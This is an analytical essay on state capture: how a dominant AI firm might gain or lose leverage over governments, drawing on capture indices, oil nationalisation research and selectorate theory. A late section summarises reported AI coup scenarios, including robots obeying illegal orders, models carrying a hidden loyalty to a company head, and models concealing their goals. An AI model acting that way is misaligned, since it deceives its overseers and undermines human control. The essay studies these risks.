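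Estonia avoided the halfway reform that Hellman describes by freeing trade and prices quickly and selling many large companies through open tenders in which foreigners could bid. This left less time for a powerful group to form around the gap between controlled and free prices and defend it. After voters replaced Mart Laar's reforming government, Tiit Vähi's more moderate one continued the reforms at the same rapid pace. Each Baltic country changed its prime minister at least four times in these years, so a businessman who had bought one government's favour could not count on the next.

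Estonia also had an easier task because it was small, had no oil or gas fields like Russia's to fight over, and wanted to join the European Union. Its leaders' choices probably mattered, but one cannot tell how much from a single country.

In Hungary, fewer than 10% of firms complained of bought laws, but 43.9% reported government intervention on the same average. A state can thus be deeply involved in business without much capture, at least of the kind the survey measured.

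### Would half-built AI rules create the same winners?

No study has tested Hellman's argument on AI companies, but it is specific enough to apply to them. It requires a gap in the rules that earns a few firms a large rent, a further reform that would close the gap, and firms with enough influence to block that reform.

A government might require a licence for the most capable AI models without yet requiring licensed firms to make switching easy for customers. The licence would keep newcomers out, and customers who had built their work around one firm's system could not easily leave. That firm would support the licence and oppose a rule on switching. Its position would resemble that of some producers after communism, who could charge monopoly prices once the state had freed prices but not yet let in competitors. A ban on Chinese open-weight models could have a similar effect if nothing were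 done to increase competition among American firms.

This differs from ordinary dislike of regulation if the firm defends the existing rules as well as opposing new ones. The oil exporter wanted neither central planning nor a free market. An AI company is behaving as Hellman's winners did if it fights both the repeal of the licence and the rule on switching, whereas one that would be happy to see the licence abolished is simply against regulation.

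The effect may be weaker in AI than in oil, for two reasons. First, the exporter could work out what the price gap would earn him next year, but the leading AI model has changed every couple of months, so a firm that is ahead today cannot be sure it will collect the rent. Second, the losers are better organised than Russian pensioners were. Some of them are companies that signed the letter against restrictions on open models. Both differences would shrink if one firm became dominant, because it could then expect to keep the rent and many of those companies might depend on its systems.

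A dominant AI firm would have one protection that Yukos lacked. Rosneft could keep the oil flowing, but a government that seized an AI company might be unable to build the company's next model. That would make the government slower to seize the firm, but it would not make a bought exemption permanent. If the exemption rested on one president's decree, the next president could cancel it without seizing the firm.

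## Do measures of state capture differ by type of regime?

The 1999 survey covered only former communist countries, so it could not show how capture varies between democracies and dictatorships elsewhere. Kaufmann, who helped design it, later built a State Capture Index that covers 172 countries. Autocracies generally score worse on it than democracies. But the index counts capture by rulers as well as by businesses, so the scores don't show that a firm could take over an autocracy more easily.

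### How the index works

Kaufmann combined 19 existing measures from 1996 to 2022 and averaged them over nine three-year periods. Eleven come from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project in which experts rate each country's institutions. Four come from the World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators, and four from a database on inequality.

He grouped the measures into three components and gave each country a percentile rank on each, from 0 for the least capture to 100 for the most. The index is the simple average of the ranks:

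*State Capture Index* = (*L* + *P* + *E*) / 3

Here *L* is the rank for capture of the rule of law, *P* the rank for capture of political access and policy, and *E* the rank for an environment that enables capture. The following example uses two invented countries.

| Component | Main inputs | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *L*: rule of law | Corruption in the legislature, judiciary, executive and media; lack of an independent high court | 30 | 85 |
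| *P*: political access and policy | Political power of the rich; secret campaign donations; vote buying; spending on favoured groups; little public justification or consultation | 45 | 70 |
| *E*: enabling environment | Poor governance scores; share of income and wealth held by the top 1% and 0.1% | 60 | 65 |
| Index | Average of the three ranks | 45 | 73.3 |

Inequality makes up half of the index's third component, and so about a sixth of the whole index. Disclosure of campaign donations makes up an eighth of the second component, or about one twenty-fourth of the index. Lobbying is not an input. The index therefore gives little direct weight to the channels that a firm would use in a democracy with heavy lobbying.

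Ranks also show only the order of countries, so we can say that Country B is more captured than Country A by this measure, but not by how much. Kaufmann advises readers to ignore differences of less than five to eight points.

### How countries score

When Kaufmann plots all 172 countries for 2020 to 2022, most autocracies are near the top of the scale, "arguably at least partly by construction", while democracies are spread too widely for regime type to predict much about their scores. The Nordic countries and the Netherlands score low on both capture and corruption. The United States and Chile have low to middling corruption but rank substantially worse on capture. Kaufmann added in June 2024 that this gap was also particularly wide in Britain and Hungary. Slovakia and Greece, by contrast, have more corruption than capture.

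Capture and corruption ranks differ by at least ten points in 78 of the 172 countries, so an ordinary corruption index is a poor substitute for a capture index. Measures of bribery miss the legal capture that Kaufmann expects in rich countries, which may help explain the gap between the two ranks for the United States. Part of that gap may also come from how he built the index, because inequality raises a country's capture score but isn't included in its corruption score. Both the United States and Chile are very unequal. Great wealth may help its owners influence laws, but inequality doesn't prove that they have.

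Scores also change over time. Between the first and last periods, 61 countries' scores rose or fell by at least ten points, and some others changed a lot and then returned. Armenia's score rose sharply and then fell, while Serbia's improved and then got worse. The American score rose substantially after 1996, including a sharp rise during Donald Trump's first term, and then began to reverse. These changes suggest that a country's history doesn't fix how captured it will be, and that a ranking of regimes could go out of date within a few years.

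### A high score does not identify the captor

Russia's score started high in the 1990s and then rose substantially, even though the oligarchs lost most of their political power under Putin. If the index measured only the power of firms, the score should have fallen. It rose because the index also counts corrupt institutions and obedient judges, which a state controlled by its ruler has too.

The index's inputs make it hard to distinguish capture by businesses from control by a president. Suppose a president replaces independent judges with his friends and closes critical newspapers, and no company has asked him to. The country's score would rise, because the lack of an independent high court makes up a fifth of the first component, and press freedom is part of the World Bank's Voice and Accountability indicator, which makes up an eighth of the third. Yet businesses would have gained nothing,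 and might even have lost the courts that protected them from the president. Country B would score 73.3 whether a mining magnate pays its judges or the president tells them how to rule.

Kaufmann writes that capture of the state and capture by the state call for different analysis, and that two countries with similar scores may have different captors. He also worries that if the definition covered every abuse of power, no state would count as uncaptured. According to David-Barrett's *State Capture and Inequality* (2021), the problem has grown since the 1990s because politicians rather than businesspeople now often drive capture, and there may be no single captor. In a typical network, the government hands out contracts and posts, and friendly businesses provide donations and favourable news coverage in return.

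The comparison between regimes is also partly circular. Kaufmann used V-Dem's classification to sort countries into democracies and autocracies, and V-Dem also provided most of the inputs to his capture index. An unfree country is therefore likely to get both the autocratic label and a high score. Using the index to test his hypothesis that capture pushes democracies towards autocracy would have the same problem. A fall in judicial independence would raise the capture score, but it is also part of what people mean by a slide into autocracy.

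Another difficulty with expert ratings is that outsiders can see some kinds of capture more easily than others. *Varieties of state capture* (Ismail 2025) argues that where institutions are strong, a captor has to change formal rules or replace officials, which leaves evidence that journalists in a democracy can publish. Where institutions are weak, the captor can bypass them through private deals. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, for example, businesspeople and politicians may have arrangements that outsiders cannot trace to a particular company. The index could therefore understate firms' power in weak states and overstate it in autocracies with strong rulers.

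The index's data also stop in 2022. Kaufmann (2025) still called it "a preliminary index as work in progress" in his June 2025 lecture, *From Corruption to Governance to the 'Elephant in the Room'*, and he used the same figures that September in *On Corruption Measurement 'Futures'*. The World Bank revised the method behind its governance indicators in 2025, so anyone who extends the index will have to check whether old and new scores are comparable.

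The missing years matter most for the United States. The online journal Just Security argues that many recent events there seem to fit a definition of state capture, including the extensive use of presidential pardons, political control of parts of the Justice Department, and apparent financial gains by the president's family and friends. These events would probably raise the American score. But they mostly concern what a president can do for himself and his allies, and a firm that benefits from his favour may still be unable to refuse his demands.

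### Where companies have friends in office

Data on individual companies give a closer view of business than the index does. In *Politically Connected Firms*, Faccio (2006) looked for ties to national politics among more than 20,000 listed companies in 47 countries. She counted a company as connected if a top officer, or a shareholder who controlled at least 10% of the votes, was a head of state, a minister or a member of parliament. She also counted close ties to a leading politician or party, such as a well-known friendship, and relatives of ministers. She left out relatives of ordinary members of parliament because the information was too hard to find.

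Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt study shows strong ties between companies and politicians worldwide* (2003) reports that 541 politically connected companies made up almost 3% of listed companies but close to 8% of the world's stock market value. Indonesia, Russia, Malaysia and Thailand had the most such companies, while Argentina, Brazil, Colombia and Peru had the fewest. Winecoff and Danzman note that connected companies accounted for more than a quarter of stock market value in Malaysia, Russia, Thailand and the United Kingdom.

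The United Kingdom is on that list, so such ties also occur in democracies. Members of the British parliament may sit on company boards, and Faccio found fewer connections where rules restrict officials more. Connections were more common in corrupt countries and in those with barriers to foreign investment. They were also more common in more transparent countries, perhaps partly because they are easier to find there.

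Faccio (2007), in *The Characteristics of Politically Connected Firms*, then compared 458 of these companies with 15,733 unconnected ones.

| Average | Connected | Unconnected |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term debt as a share of capital | 28.1% | 24.2% |
| Taxes as a share of profit | 29.7% | 32.7% |
| Share of the industry's stock market value in the country | 18.0% | 9.5% |

She treats high debt as a sign that banks are willing to lend. Connected companies were also about three times as large on average, which could explain some of these differences. After she allowed for size and other features, connected companies still had more debt and larger market shares. The tax advantage was statistically significant only for companies connected through an owner. A connection through an owner also added 11.6 percentage points to market share, compared with 1.9 for a connection through a director. Companies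 linked to a minister paid interest rates about 1.1 percentage points lower. Most of the gaps were wider in more corrupt countries.

Despite these advantages, connected companies had poorer accounting results. This may be because failing companies seek political help, or because political help allows badly run companies to survive. *Political Connections and Corporate Bailouts* (Faccio, Masulis and McConnell, 2006) found evidence for the second explanation in a study of 450 connected firms in 35 countries. Connected firms were more likely to be bailed out than similar unconnected firms, and those that were bailed out did worse afterwards than other rescued firms. A dominant AI firm would presumably not need political connections to get a bailout, since a government that relied on its systems would have its own reasons to keep it running.

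None of this establishes whether the politician or the company is in control. A minister who owns 10% of a cement company may be serving the company or making it serve him. Share prices can at least show whether a company's advantage depends on one person. Faccio cites Raymond Fisman's finding that shares in companies linked to President Suharto of Indonesia fell on rumours that his health was worsening. A later study found no such effect on companies tied to the American vice president Dick Cheney when he had major health problems. One comparison can't prove a general difference between dictatorships and democracies, especially since Cheney was not the president. But investors evidently doubted that Suharto's associates would keep their privileges without him, and a firm in that position could not expect to keep ruling after a change of leader.

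### What the data imply for a new arrival

The index and Faccio's data both describe existing relationships, whereas an AI firm would be a newcomer in most countries. A high score may even mean that the firm would find it harder to gain influence, because captors who already control the courts and ministries have reason to keep a rival out or demand a share of its profits. Where the captor is a ruler, the firm would have to accept his terms, but where several businesses buy laws from a divided government, it may be able to buy them too.

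The index's components are more useful here than its total. In Country A, the courts are fairly clean but wealth is concentrated, so a firm would do best to seek influence legally, through donations or expert advice. In Country B, where the rule of law is much weaker, the firm would need the support of whoever controls the judges, and could lose its property if that person turned against it. The wide gap between capture and corruption in the United States suggests that a firm could find more openings for legal influence there than the country's corruption ranking implies. The index doesn't show whether the firm would then win disputes with a president.

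A newcomer can also acquire connections fairly quickly. *Political Connections and Government Contracting*, a study of defence contracts in many countries, found that firms won contracts worth about 40% more when their management included former military personnel from the country awarding the contract. The increase was 54% for firms incorporated abroad and 29% for domestic ones, perhaps because domestic firms already had connections. An American AI company could likewise hire a foreign country's retired officers to help it sell to that country's defence ministry. Larger contracts might make the ministry more dependent on the company, though they would not by themselves give the company a say over policy.

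None of these measures includes that kind of dependence. Norway scores very low for capture on Kaufmann's index. If its tax office, hospitals and army all came to rely on one company's models, none of the index's 19 inputs would have to change. The score would rise only later, if the company used its position to corrupt officials or get favourable laws, and by then the government might find it hard to replace.

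## What decides whether the firm or the government has the upper hand?

Kaufmann's index and Faccio's data show how close businesses are to governments, but not which side gives way when they disagree. David Kang's *Crony Capitalism* (2002), which compares South Korea and the Philippines, argues that this depends on how united each side is. Research on foreign investment adds that the balance of power shifts over time, often against whichever side has already committed itself.

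### Kang's four outcomes

Kang calls a state coherent if its leaders can set goals independently of outside groups and make officials pursue them. In a divided state, leaders barely hold on to office, and officials answer to several masters and can play them off against each other. He calls business concentrated if a few large groups, each active in many industries, dominate the economy, and dispersed if there are many smaller firms.

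| | Coherent state | Divided state |
|---|---|---|
| **Concentrated business** | Mutual hostages, with moderate corruption | Business captures the state, with a lot of corruption |
| **Dispersed business** | Predatory state, with a lot of corruption | Neither side dominates, with little corruption |

The rulers of a coherent state can take what they like from many small firms, by seizing property or asking for "donations", because no single firm matters enough to refuse. When a few big business groups face a divided state, they put pressure on politicians instead. Politicians who can't risk offending these groups give them cheap loans and import licences, and policy becomes incoherent as the demands pile up.

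If the government and business are both divided, a firm that dislikes one official's price for a favour can go to another official, so bribes fall towards zero. Kang thinks competition between firms also lowers the price, which is less convincing, since rival buyers normally push prices up. A better reason may be that a favour is worth little if every competitor can get it too.

If both sides are united, each can do the other serious harm. Kang compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. The government and the businesses would each like all the rents, but each expects the other to retaliate, so they usually share them, though they may instead fight until both are exhausted. Kang's main example is South Korea under Park Chung-hee, who tried to exploit the country's conglomerates and found that he couldn't.

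A firm can also gain leverage over a government by holding compromising information about politicians. When prosecutors arrested the chairman of the bankrupt company Hanbo Steel in 1997, he signalled that he would implicate bankers and politicians if the prosecutors pressed the case too hard. A court convicted him, but Kang notes that the authorities did not pursue the case very vigorously.

Kang suggests that many rich democracies come close to the outcome in which neither government nor business dominates. A dominant AI firm could change that even under the same constitution, because the divided government would face one supplier it could not replace. By Kang's logic, the firm could then capture the state. In a coherent state, the same firm would turn a predatory relationship into one of mutual hostages, which would protect the firm without putting it in charge.

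This extrapolates from two countries. Kang judged the coherence of their governments from detailed case histories, because he had no single way to measure it, and he did not try to explain how either side became united. An AI firm could make a state more coherent by helping a president watch his officials, or deepen its divisions by selling rival agencies separate systems. The conglomerates Kang studied also owned businesses in many industries, whereas an AI firm might own little outside its own, even if companies everywhere used its models.

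### The same firm facing one ministry, then three

Suppose an AI firm wants to be exempt from a rule that would help its customers switch to other suppliers. The exemption would be worth $100 million a year to the firm and cost a ministry $2 million a year in extra work. In return, the firm can offer cheap access to its systems or, in a more corrupt country, a bribe.

If one united ministry controls the exemption, neither side gains anything unless they agree. They have $98 million to share, and if both can wait equally long, they might split it evenly. The firm would then give the ministry $51 million in money or services. After the ministry covers its $2 million in costs, each side would gain $49 million.

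Now suppose that the ministries of trade, defence and digital affairs can each grant the exemption alone, and that each wants the firm's help for itself. Digital affairs asks for $51 million, trade offers the exemption for $30 million, and defence offers it for $15 million. They keep undercutting each other until the price is a little above $2 million, because granting the exemption for less would not be worthwhile. The firm keeps nearly $98 million, about twice as much as before, although its technology has not changed.

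If the firm instead needed approval from all three ministries, each might demand $40 million. The total of $120 million would be more than the exemption is worth, so the firm would give up. The economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, from whom Kang took his distinction between coherent and divided states, pointed out in 1993 that officials who each control a separate permit may together charge more than a single official would.

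So a divided government helps the firm only where one part can act without the others. In a lobbying-heavy democracy, a firm may need just one committee to block a bill but many people's agreement to pass one. It would therefore be easier for the firm to keep existing rules that favour it than to get new ones, and Hellman's early winners only needed to keep existing rules.

A government can improve its position by giving one ministry sole authority or by keeping a second supplier. If two equally good AI firms wanted the exemption and only one could have it, a ministry with sole authority could charge the winner close to $100 million. When a firm profits by making ministries compete to grant it favours, the head of government has a reason to stop the competition. A favour the firm got cheaply from one ministry may not last once that ministry loses its authority.

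### How the bargain changes once the money is spent

In the 1960s and 1970s, the Harvard economist Raymond Vernon noticed that foreign companies often lost bargaining power after they invested, a pattern he called the obsolescing bargain. Before a company opens a mine, the government needs its money and skills, and the company can go elsewhere, so the company gets generous terms. Once the company has paid for the mine, it can't move it. By then the government also knows the ore is there, and local people are learning to run the mine. The government can demand higher taxes or a share of the company, and the company will usually agree as long as staying is better than abandoning what it has built.

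Oil followed a similar path. According to *Productivity, Nationalization, and the Role of “News”* (Çakır Melek, 2014), developing countries at first could not afford exploration or bear its risk. As the technology matured and skills spread, bargaining power shifted to their governments. More than 35 countries took over foreign oil interests between 1970 and 1976.

Data centres fit Vernon's account fairly well. Before construction, a firm can ask several governments to compete with tax relief and cheap electricity. Afterwards, the government that won can raise the tax or the price of power. But chips become outdated within a few years, while an oil field can produce for decades. A government that treats the firm badly may find that nobody replaces the old chips, so the firm regains some power whenever the hardware needs renewing.

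The firm can also spread out its investment. If it plans a $10 billion site in five equal stages, a government that seizes the first stage gets $2 billion of equipment and loses the other four. Oil companies seem to behave this way. *Investing, Producing and Paying Taxes Under Weak Property Rights* (Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez, 2022) studied all the oil majors' assets that started production between 1974 and 1999, and found that the companies invested, produced and paid taxes later where property rights were weak. The paper's explanation is that delay gives the government a reason to keep its word when no court can force it to. Such countries may also have worse roads and slower officials, which could cause delays even if the companies weren't delaying on purpose.

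A firm can keep its model weights abroad and let a ministry use the model over the internet, which leaves the host government almost nothing to seize. The sunk costs are mostly the government's, because the ministry has retrained its staff and reorganised its records around the system. The government's bargaining position therefore goes from strong, while it can still choose between suppliers, to weak once it has adopted the system, which is the reverse of what Vernon described.

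A government that foresees this could insist on keeping a working copy of the weights in the country. The copy would protect the government from being cut off, but it would not stop the firm from selling the model elsewhere. It would also become outdated quickly, and within months it might be no better than an open-weight model that anyone can download.

Researchers can leave too, unless a government stops them at the border. A firm can keep most of them in its home country and send only sales and support staff abroad. Under Vernon's argument, a host government therefore has power over little more than the local data centres. A home government has the founders, the head office and many of the researchers within its reach from the start.

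### What made governments seize oil companies

The best evidence on when governments act against firms comes from oil, because oil prices are public and seizures of oil companies rarely go unnoticed. *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, 2011) examines nationalisations around the world from 1960 to 2006 and finds that governments were more likely to nationalise when oil prices were high and political institutions were weak.

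An earlier version, which the economists summarised for VoxEU, covered 73 nationalisations up to 2002. They compared the oil price with its long-term trend and used two ratings of institutions, one for limits on the executive and one for democracy. They also used country fixed effects, which compare each country with itself at other times, so the link with weak institutions can't simply come from permanent differences between countries, such as Venezuela having more oil than Norway or a different colonial history.

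A high price can lead to seizure even though the government could raise taxes as the price goes up, because a company will invest on those terms only if it trusts the government not to take more later. That trust is hard to establish when the government both signs the contract and enforces it. A former head of BP said that his industry had no such thing as "a contract that is not renegotiated".

In a simplified version of their argument, a government gains by seizing the company when

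*P* > *L*

where *P* is the profit that the company would otherwise keep this year and *L* is the later income that the state would lose, on balance, by running the field less well. Suppose a field makes $4 billion a year, half of which goes in tax, and *L* is $3 billion. Seizing it would gain the state $2 billion now, which isn't worth it. If a boom raises this year's profit to $8 billion, the gain is $4 billion, and seizure pays. And if the ruler expects to be gone in a few years and nobody can restrain him, he may count only half of *L*, or $1.5 billion. He would then seize the field even without a boom.

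Mahdavi (2014) used separate data on when states set up national oil companies and also found that they did so more often when oil prices were high and where the executive faced few limits. But most of the nationalisations Guriev and colleagues counted took place in the 1970s, when governments were also copying one another and asserting their independence from former colonial powers. Fixed effects can't account for changes within a country, such as a coup that both weakens parliament and brings in a leader who wants the oil. Seizure was also rare. Stephen Kobrin, whose data Guriev and colleagues extended, found that developing countries seized less than 5% of their foreign-owned firms between 1960 and 1976.

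For an AI firm, the equivalent of a high oil price would be a sudden rise in what the government could immediately gain from it. A war in which the firm's cyber tools gave a decisive advantage would be more tempting than profit, especially to a ruler who thought he might lose office if he lost the war. Profit may not be the attraction, since Anthropic was still making an operating loss in late 2026.

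### Weak legal limits help both sides

A firm can more easily buy a favourable decree where courts and parliaments are weak. Tarko and Aligica (2015) observe that in very corrupt countries, politically connected firms may operate outside laws that bind their competitors. Yet Guriev and colleagues found that a government with few legal limits is also more likely to seize companies. If both are true, the same country should swing between the two outcomes as its government becomes more or less united.

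Kang describes such a swing in the Philippines. From 1946 to 1972, when the president and Congress fought over their powers, businesses demanded more favours than the state could handle. Ferdinand Marcos then declared martial law and used the state to take wealth for himself and his associates. Martial law both united the government and removed legal limits, so this isn't a clean test. Russia is a somewhat better test, because the 1993 constitution was in force both when bankers won the loans-for-shares auctions and when the state broke up Yukos.

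Weak legal limits, however, seem to help whichever side is already more united. In Belarus and Uzbekistan, where the state was more united, legal limits were weak but few firms complained that laws were being bought.

Strong courts protect the firm more than the government. They make it hard for a government to take a company without paying for it, but they don't stop the company from donating to campaigns or lobbying for rules that favour it. A firm that wants lasting influence might therefore do best in a country with reliable courts and divided policymaking, where it can win favours and keep them. An unchecked ruler would grant favours faster but could also take them back.

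Weak limits can hurt the government too. Another VoxEU article, on oil contracts, reports that countries better able to keep their promises get companies to carry more of the risk of price changes. An AI firm might similarly ask an unreliable government to pay in advance, or refuse to put its newest chips in that country.

### Why researchers are harder to seize than oil

Even oil was not easy to take over. Çakır Melek compared barrels produced per worker in four countries with the American figure, using averages for the five years before nationalisation and the five years after. The ratio fell by about 30% in Algeria, 34% in Venezuela, 53% in Peru and 60% in Colombia. It fell partly because governments hired more workers, so total output dropped by less than these percentages. In Algeria, output kept growing, though more slowly.

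Much of the loss seems to have come from experts leaving. In 1962, 98% of the managers and engineers in Algeria's oil industry were foreign, but by 1971 only 28% were. In Venezuela, companies had long expected the nationalisation of 1975, and from the late 1950s they explored less and employed fewer people. Çakır Melek's model of the Venezuelan industry reproduces about 80% of the path of its productivity, and the change in the workforce is an important cause. In the model, a sudden nationalisation would have done more damage at first but less in the long run, because the companies would not have spent years cutting back.

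A government that took over an AI firm would depend on the experts even more than one that took over an oil company. Oil stays in the ground while a country trains new engineers, and Algeria had about ten years to train them. If an AI firm's researchers left, rivals could overtake its current model within a couple of months. Researchers who stayed against their will could also work slowly or hide what they knew, and few officials could tell.

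For this reason, a sensible government would probably try to control the firm without driving out its staff. In December 2006 Shell had to sell a controlling stake in the Sakhalin-2 oil field to Gazprom after a Russian environmental agency threatened its licence. In Venezuela the next year, ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips left, but Total, Statoil, BP and Chevron gave up control to the state oil company and stayed. A government could likewise demand a majority stake in an AI firm, or the right to approve its customers, and let the researchers keep their jobs and high pay. Some would resign anyway, but most might stay if there were few comparable jobs elsewhere.

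Automation could make an AI firm easier to seize. If AI systems eventually do most of the research, more of the firm's value will lie in its model weights and chips. A government that took those might keep improving the models with only a small staff, much as Rosneft kept pumping oil from the fields it had taken from Yukos.

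## What does coalition theory predict when a ruler depends on one firm?

Even a ruler with a united government and no independent courts needs some people's support, because his generals could overthrow him and his party could choose someone else. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, cite a count in which 205 of 303 authoritarian rulers between 1945 and 2002 lost power in a coup. Selectorate theory is an attempt to work out what a leader has to give the people he depends on. It treats those people as interchangeable, so it must be modified to describe a ruler who depends on a dominant AI firm.

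### Why a dictator's supporters come cheap

*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) sets out the basic model, which the same four political scientists tested in a 2003 book, *The Logic of Political Survival*. The selectorate, of size *S*, is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader, such as the voters in a democracy or the members of a ruling party. The winning coalition, of size *W*, is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power.

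In each period, the leader can spend his resources on public goods, such as national defence, which benefit everyone, or on private goods, such as monopolies and bribes, which he gives only to chosen supporters. He keeps whatever is left. In the paper's example, a leader has $1,000, which would pay for a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. If he needs ten supporters, he can give each of them $100 instead, which they will prefer. If he needs 100, he can give each only $10, and they would rather have the public good. Leaders with large coalitions should therefore spend more on things that benefit everyone.

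The theory also explains why supporters stay loyal for less than a rival offers them. A rival can promise the leader's supporters everything in the treasury if they switch sides, but nobody can stop him from replacing them with people he likes better once he is in office. In the model, a supporter who switches has a *W*/*S* probability of keeping a place in the new ruler's coalition. If a dictator needs 20 people and could choose them from 400, that probability is 5%. The dictator can pay his supporters little because they know that they are easy to replace and would probably lose everything under someone else. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest that the money he saves also helps him survive a crisis, because he can use it to reward supporters then.

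A democratic leader needs the support of a much larger part of the selectorate. Voters who switch sides have less to lose, partly because they still benefit from the new government's public goods. The leader must therefore spend more of *R* to stay in office, and usually leaves sooner.

### What an irreplaceable firm could charge

A simplified version of the model, which is not in the paper, shows how large the dictator's discount can be. It follows from the paper's main equation if the ruler provides only private goods, supporters value each extra dollar equally, and their personal liking for a leader hardly matters.

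Let *g* be what the ruler pays each supporter a year, and *q* the probability that a supporter who switches will have a place in later coalitions. People value money less if they have to wait for it, so a dollar next year is worth δ dollars now, where δ is less than 1. A loyal supporter gets *g* every year, which is worth *g*/(1 − δ) in total. One who switches gets an equal share of everything the rival has, *R*/*W*, but only once. After that he gets *g* a year with probability *q*. The ruler must pay just enough to make the two choices equal:

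*g*/(1 − δ) = *R*/*W* + δ*qg*/(1 − δ)

which gives

*g* = (*R*/*W*)(1 − δ)/(1 − δ*q*)

Suppose the ruler has $1 billion a year and needs 20 supporters, so an equal share is $50 million. If δ is 0.9 and *q* is 0.05, each supporter gets about 10.5% of that share, or $5.2 million. The ruler pays them $105 million in total and keeps $895 million.

Now suppose that one of the 20 is an AI firm that every possible ruler would need. Its *q* is 1 because any successor would have to keep paying it, so it risks nothing by switching. The ruler has to match the rival's offer in full, so the firm gets $50 million, about 9.5 times as much as an ordinary supporter.

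| Probability of a place under later rulers (*q*) | Payment as a share of *R*/*W* | Payment a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10.5% | $5.2 million |
| 0.5 | 18.2% | $9.1 million |
| 0.9 | 52.6% | $26.3 million |
| 1 | 100% | $50 million |

The quality of the firm's systems does not appear in the formula. The firm gets more because it would be safe whoever ruled, while the generals and officials beside it would not. Its advantage is smaller where these other supporters are fairly safe too. If they have a *q* of 0.5, the firm gets 5.5 times as much as each of them. The advantage also shrinks when supporters care little about next year, because they are then less afraid of losing their places. With a δ of 0.5 and a *q* of 0.05, ordinary supporters demand about half of an equal share, and the firm gets only about twice as much as each of them.

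A *q* close to 1 would also help a firm keep its influence after a change of leader, which the Guptas could not do. But the firm still would not rule. In this example the ruler pays the firm and his 19 other supporters $149 million in total and keeps $851 million, only 5% less than before. The firm is now an expensive supporter, though it could ask for favourable laws instead of cash.

The firm might also get more than the formula allows, because the model assumes that a rival offers all his supporters the same amount, and a firm that could halt the government might demand several shares. But the model also assumes that the current ruler will keep paying his supporters, and Mikhail Khodorkovsky's experience in Russia suggests that a rich company shouldn't rely on that.

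The formula is of little use for democracies. If an American president needed 70 million voters, an equal share of about $5 trillion in federal revenue would be around $71,000, too little to interest an AI company. Democratic leaders also stay in power mainly by providing public goods, which the formula leaves out. A dominant firm's power over them would more probably come from helping to provide those goods. If hospitals and tax offices ran on the firm's systems and those systems failed shortly before an election, voters might blame the government. The opposition would need the same systems if it won.

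### How a ruler can make the firm replaceable

To pay the firm less, a ruler has to reduce its *q*, and he can do so by seizing the firm. If the state took over the firm's models and kept its engineers, a future ruler would have no reason to pay the former owners. But engineers are hard to keep, as governments that nationalised oil companies discovered. Egorov and Sonin add that where the rule of law is absent, expropriation discourages other businesses from producing.

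Fear of seizure alone can have a similar effect. If the firm's owners expected any successor to take their company, their *q* would be low, and they would want the present ruler to survive. A ruler could therefore gain from a rival who threatened to nationalise the firm. The owners would try to stay on good terms with every possible successor, but a suspicious ruler could treat those contacts as disloyalty.

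A second supplier is a less violent solution. Suppose two firms are equally good and each ruler will use only one of them. Each firm then has a *q* of 0.5, and the payment falls from $50 million to $9.1 million. Even a 10% chance that later rulers could manage without the firm cuts its price by almost half. The present ruler doesn't have to hire the second firm, as long as everyone believes a successor could.

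That belief depends on how quickly a government could switch suppliers. If switching took five years, a new ruler would still have to pay the old supplier during that time, and the supplier's *q* would stay high throughout.

### If machines replace soldiers and officials

A ruler could also try to need fewer people. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that sufficiently advanced AI could replace the soldiers and officials on whom even dictators now rely. Soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd, and civil servants may resign or talk to journalists, but AI systems built to obey one person would not. In one of the report's scenarios, an army buys robots in a hurry during a confrontation with a rival power. The robots are trained to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody has made clear which comes first, so they obey some illegal orders. Forethought was writing about systems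 far more capable than those of 2025, and it expected pressure to make military systems obey the law.

Ordinary people could lose influence too. Von Knebel's *Tearing at the Seams?* (2026) argues that rulers gave people the vote partly because they needed them as soldiers, taxpayers and educated workers. It notes that most European laws on universal suffrage came around major wars. If machines did much of the fighting and production, rulers would have less reason to make such concessions. Smith (2022) predicts that a leader who mainly fears a popular revolt will enlarge his coalition, while one who mainly fears a coup will shrink it. By this argument, a ruler whose machines could put down any protest would probably shrink his coalition, because he would have less to fear from the public.

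Whether he gains from this depends on who controls the machines. Suppose they replace 15 of his 20 supporters, and he still has $1 billion and a selectorate of 400. If he controls the machines, the formula gives each of the five remaining supporters about $20 million, and he keeps $899 million, slightly more than at the start. He also has fewer supporters who could betray him.

But if one of the five is the irreplaceable firm that supplies the machines, it gets a full share of $200 million, four times as much as when there were 20 supporters. The ruler now keeps only $719 million. The firm gets more because a rival would also need just five supporters and could offer each of them more. If the firm were the only supporter that any ruler needed, it would get the whole billion under the formula. That case is artificial, since a sensible ruler would see the danger earlier, but it shows the risk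 of replacing many dispensable supporters with one company that the ruler cannot dismiss.

The supplier might not have to bargain. Forethought warns that the head of an AI company could have its systems build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to later models, eventually including the army's. Researchers have shown in experiments that a model can hide its goals until it has a chance to act on them. A ruler can have a general followed, but he might have to rely on the firm that made the models to examine them.

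Dictators have long had a similar problem with subordinates. According to Egorov and Sonin, competent subordinates are more likely to betray a ruler, and dictators tend to end up surrounded by loyal but incompetent ones. A ruler might likewise choose a weaker model from a company he controls over a better one from a company he doesn't. This would hurt him in other ways, especially if a foreign enemy had the better model.

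Forethought advises governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, and to ensure that no one person controls enough military AI to stage a coup. A dictator would have his own reasons to use several providers, since each would then be cheaper and less dangerous to him, but he would ignore the limit on control of military AI because it would restrict him.

In *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith extend selectorate theory to revolutions. In their model, a leader threatened by revolution either suppresses freedoms that help people organise, such as freedom of assembly, or offers the public more, depending partly on where his revenue comes from. A ruler funded mainly by an AI firm would have less to fear from a general strike than one who taxed millions of workers, but a quarrel with the firm could ruin him.

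### New wealth against old elites

AI could also strengthen a ruler by making new people rich. The political scientist José Kaire argues that when new sources of wealth appear, leaders can use them to bring in new allies and weaken established elites. In *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, an interview published in July 2026, he calls China the most relevant case because the state there promotes AI firms that share Xi Jinping's priorities. He adds that nobody yet knows how large the effect is.

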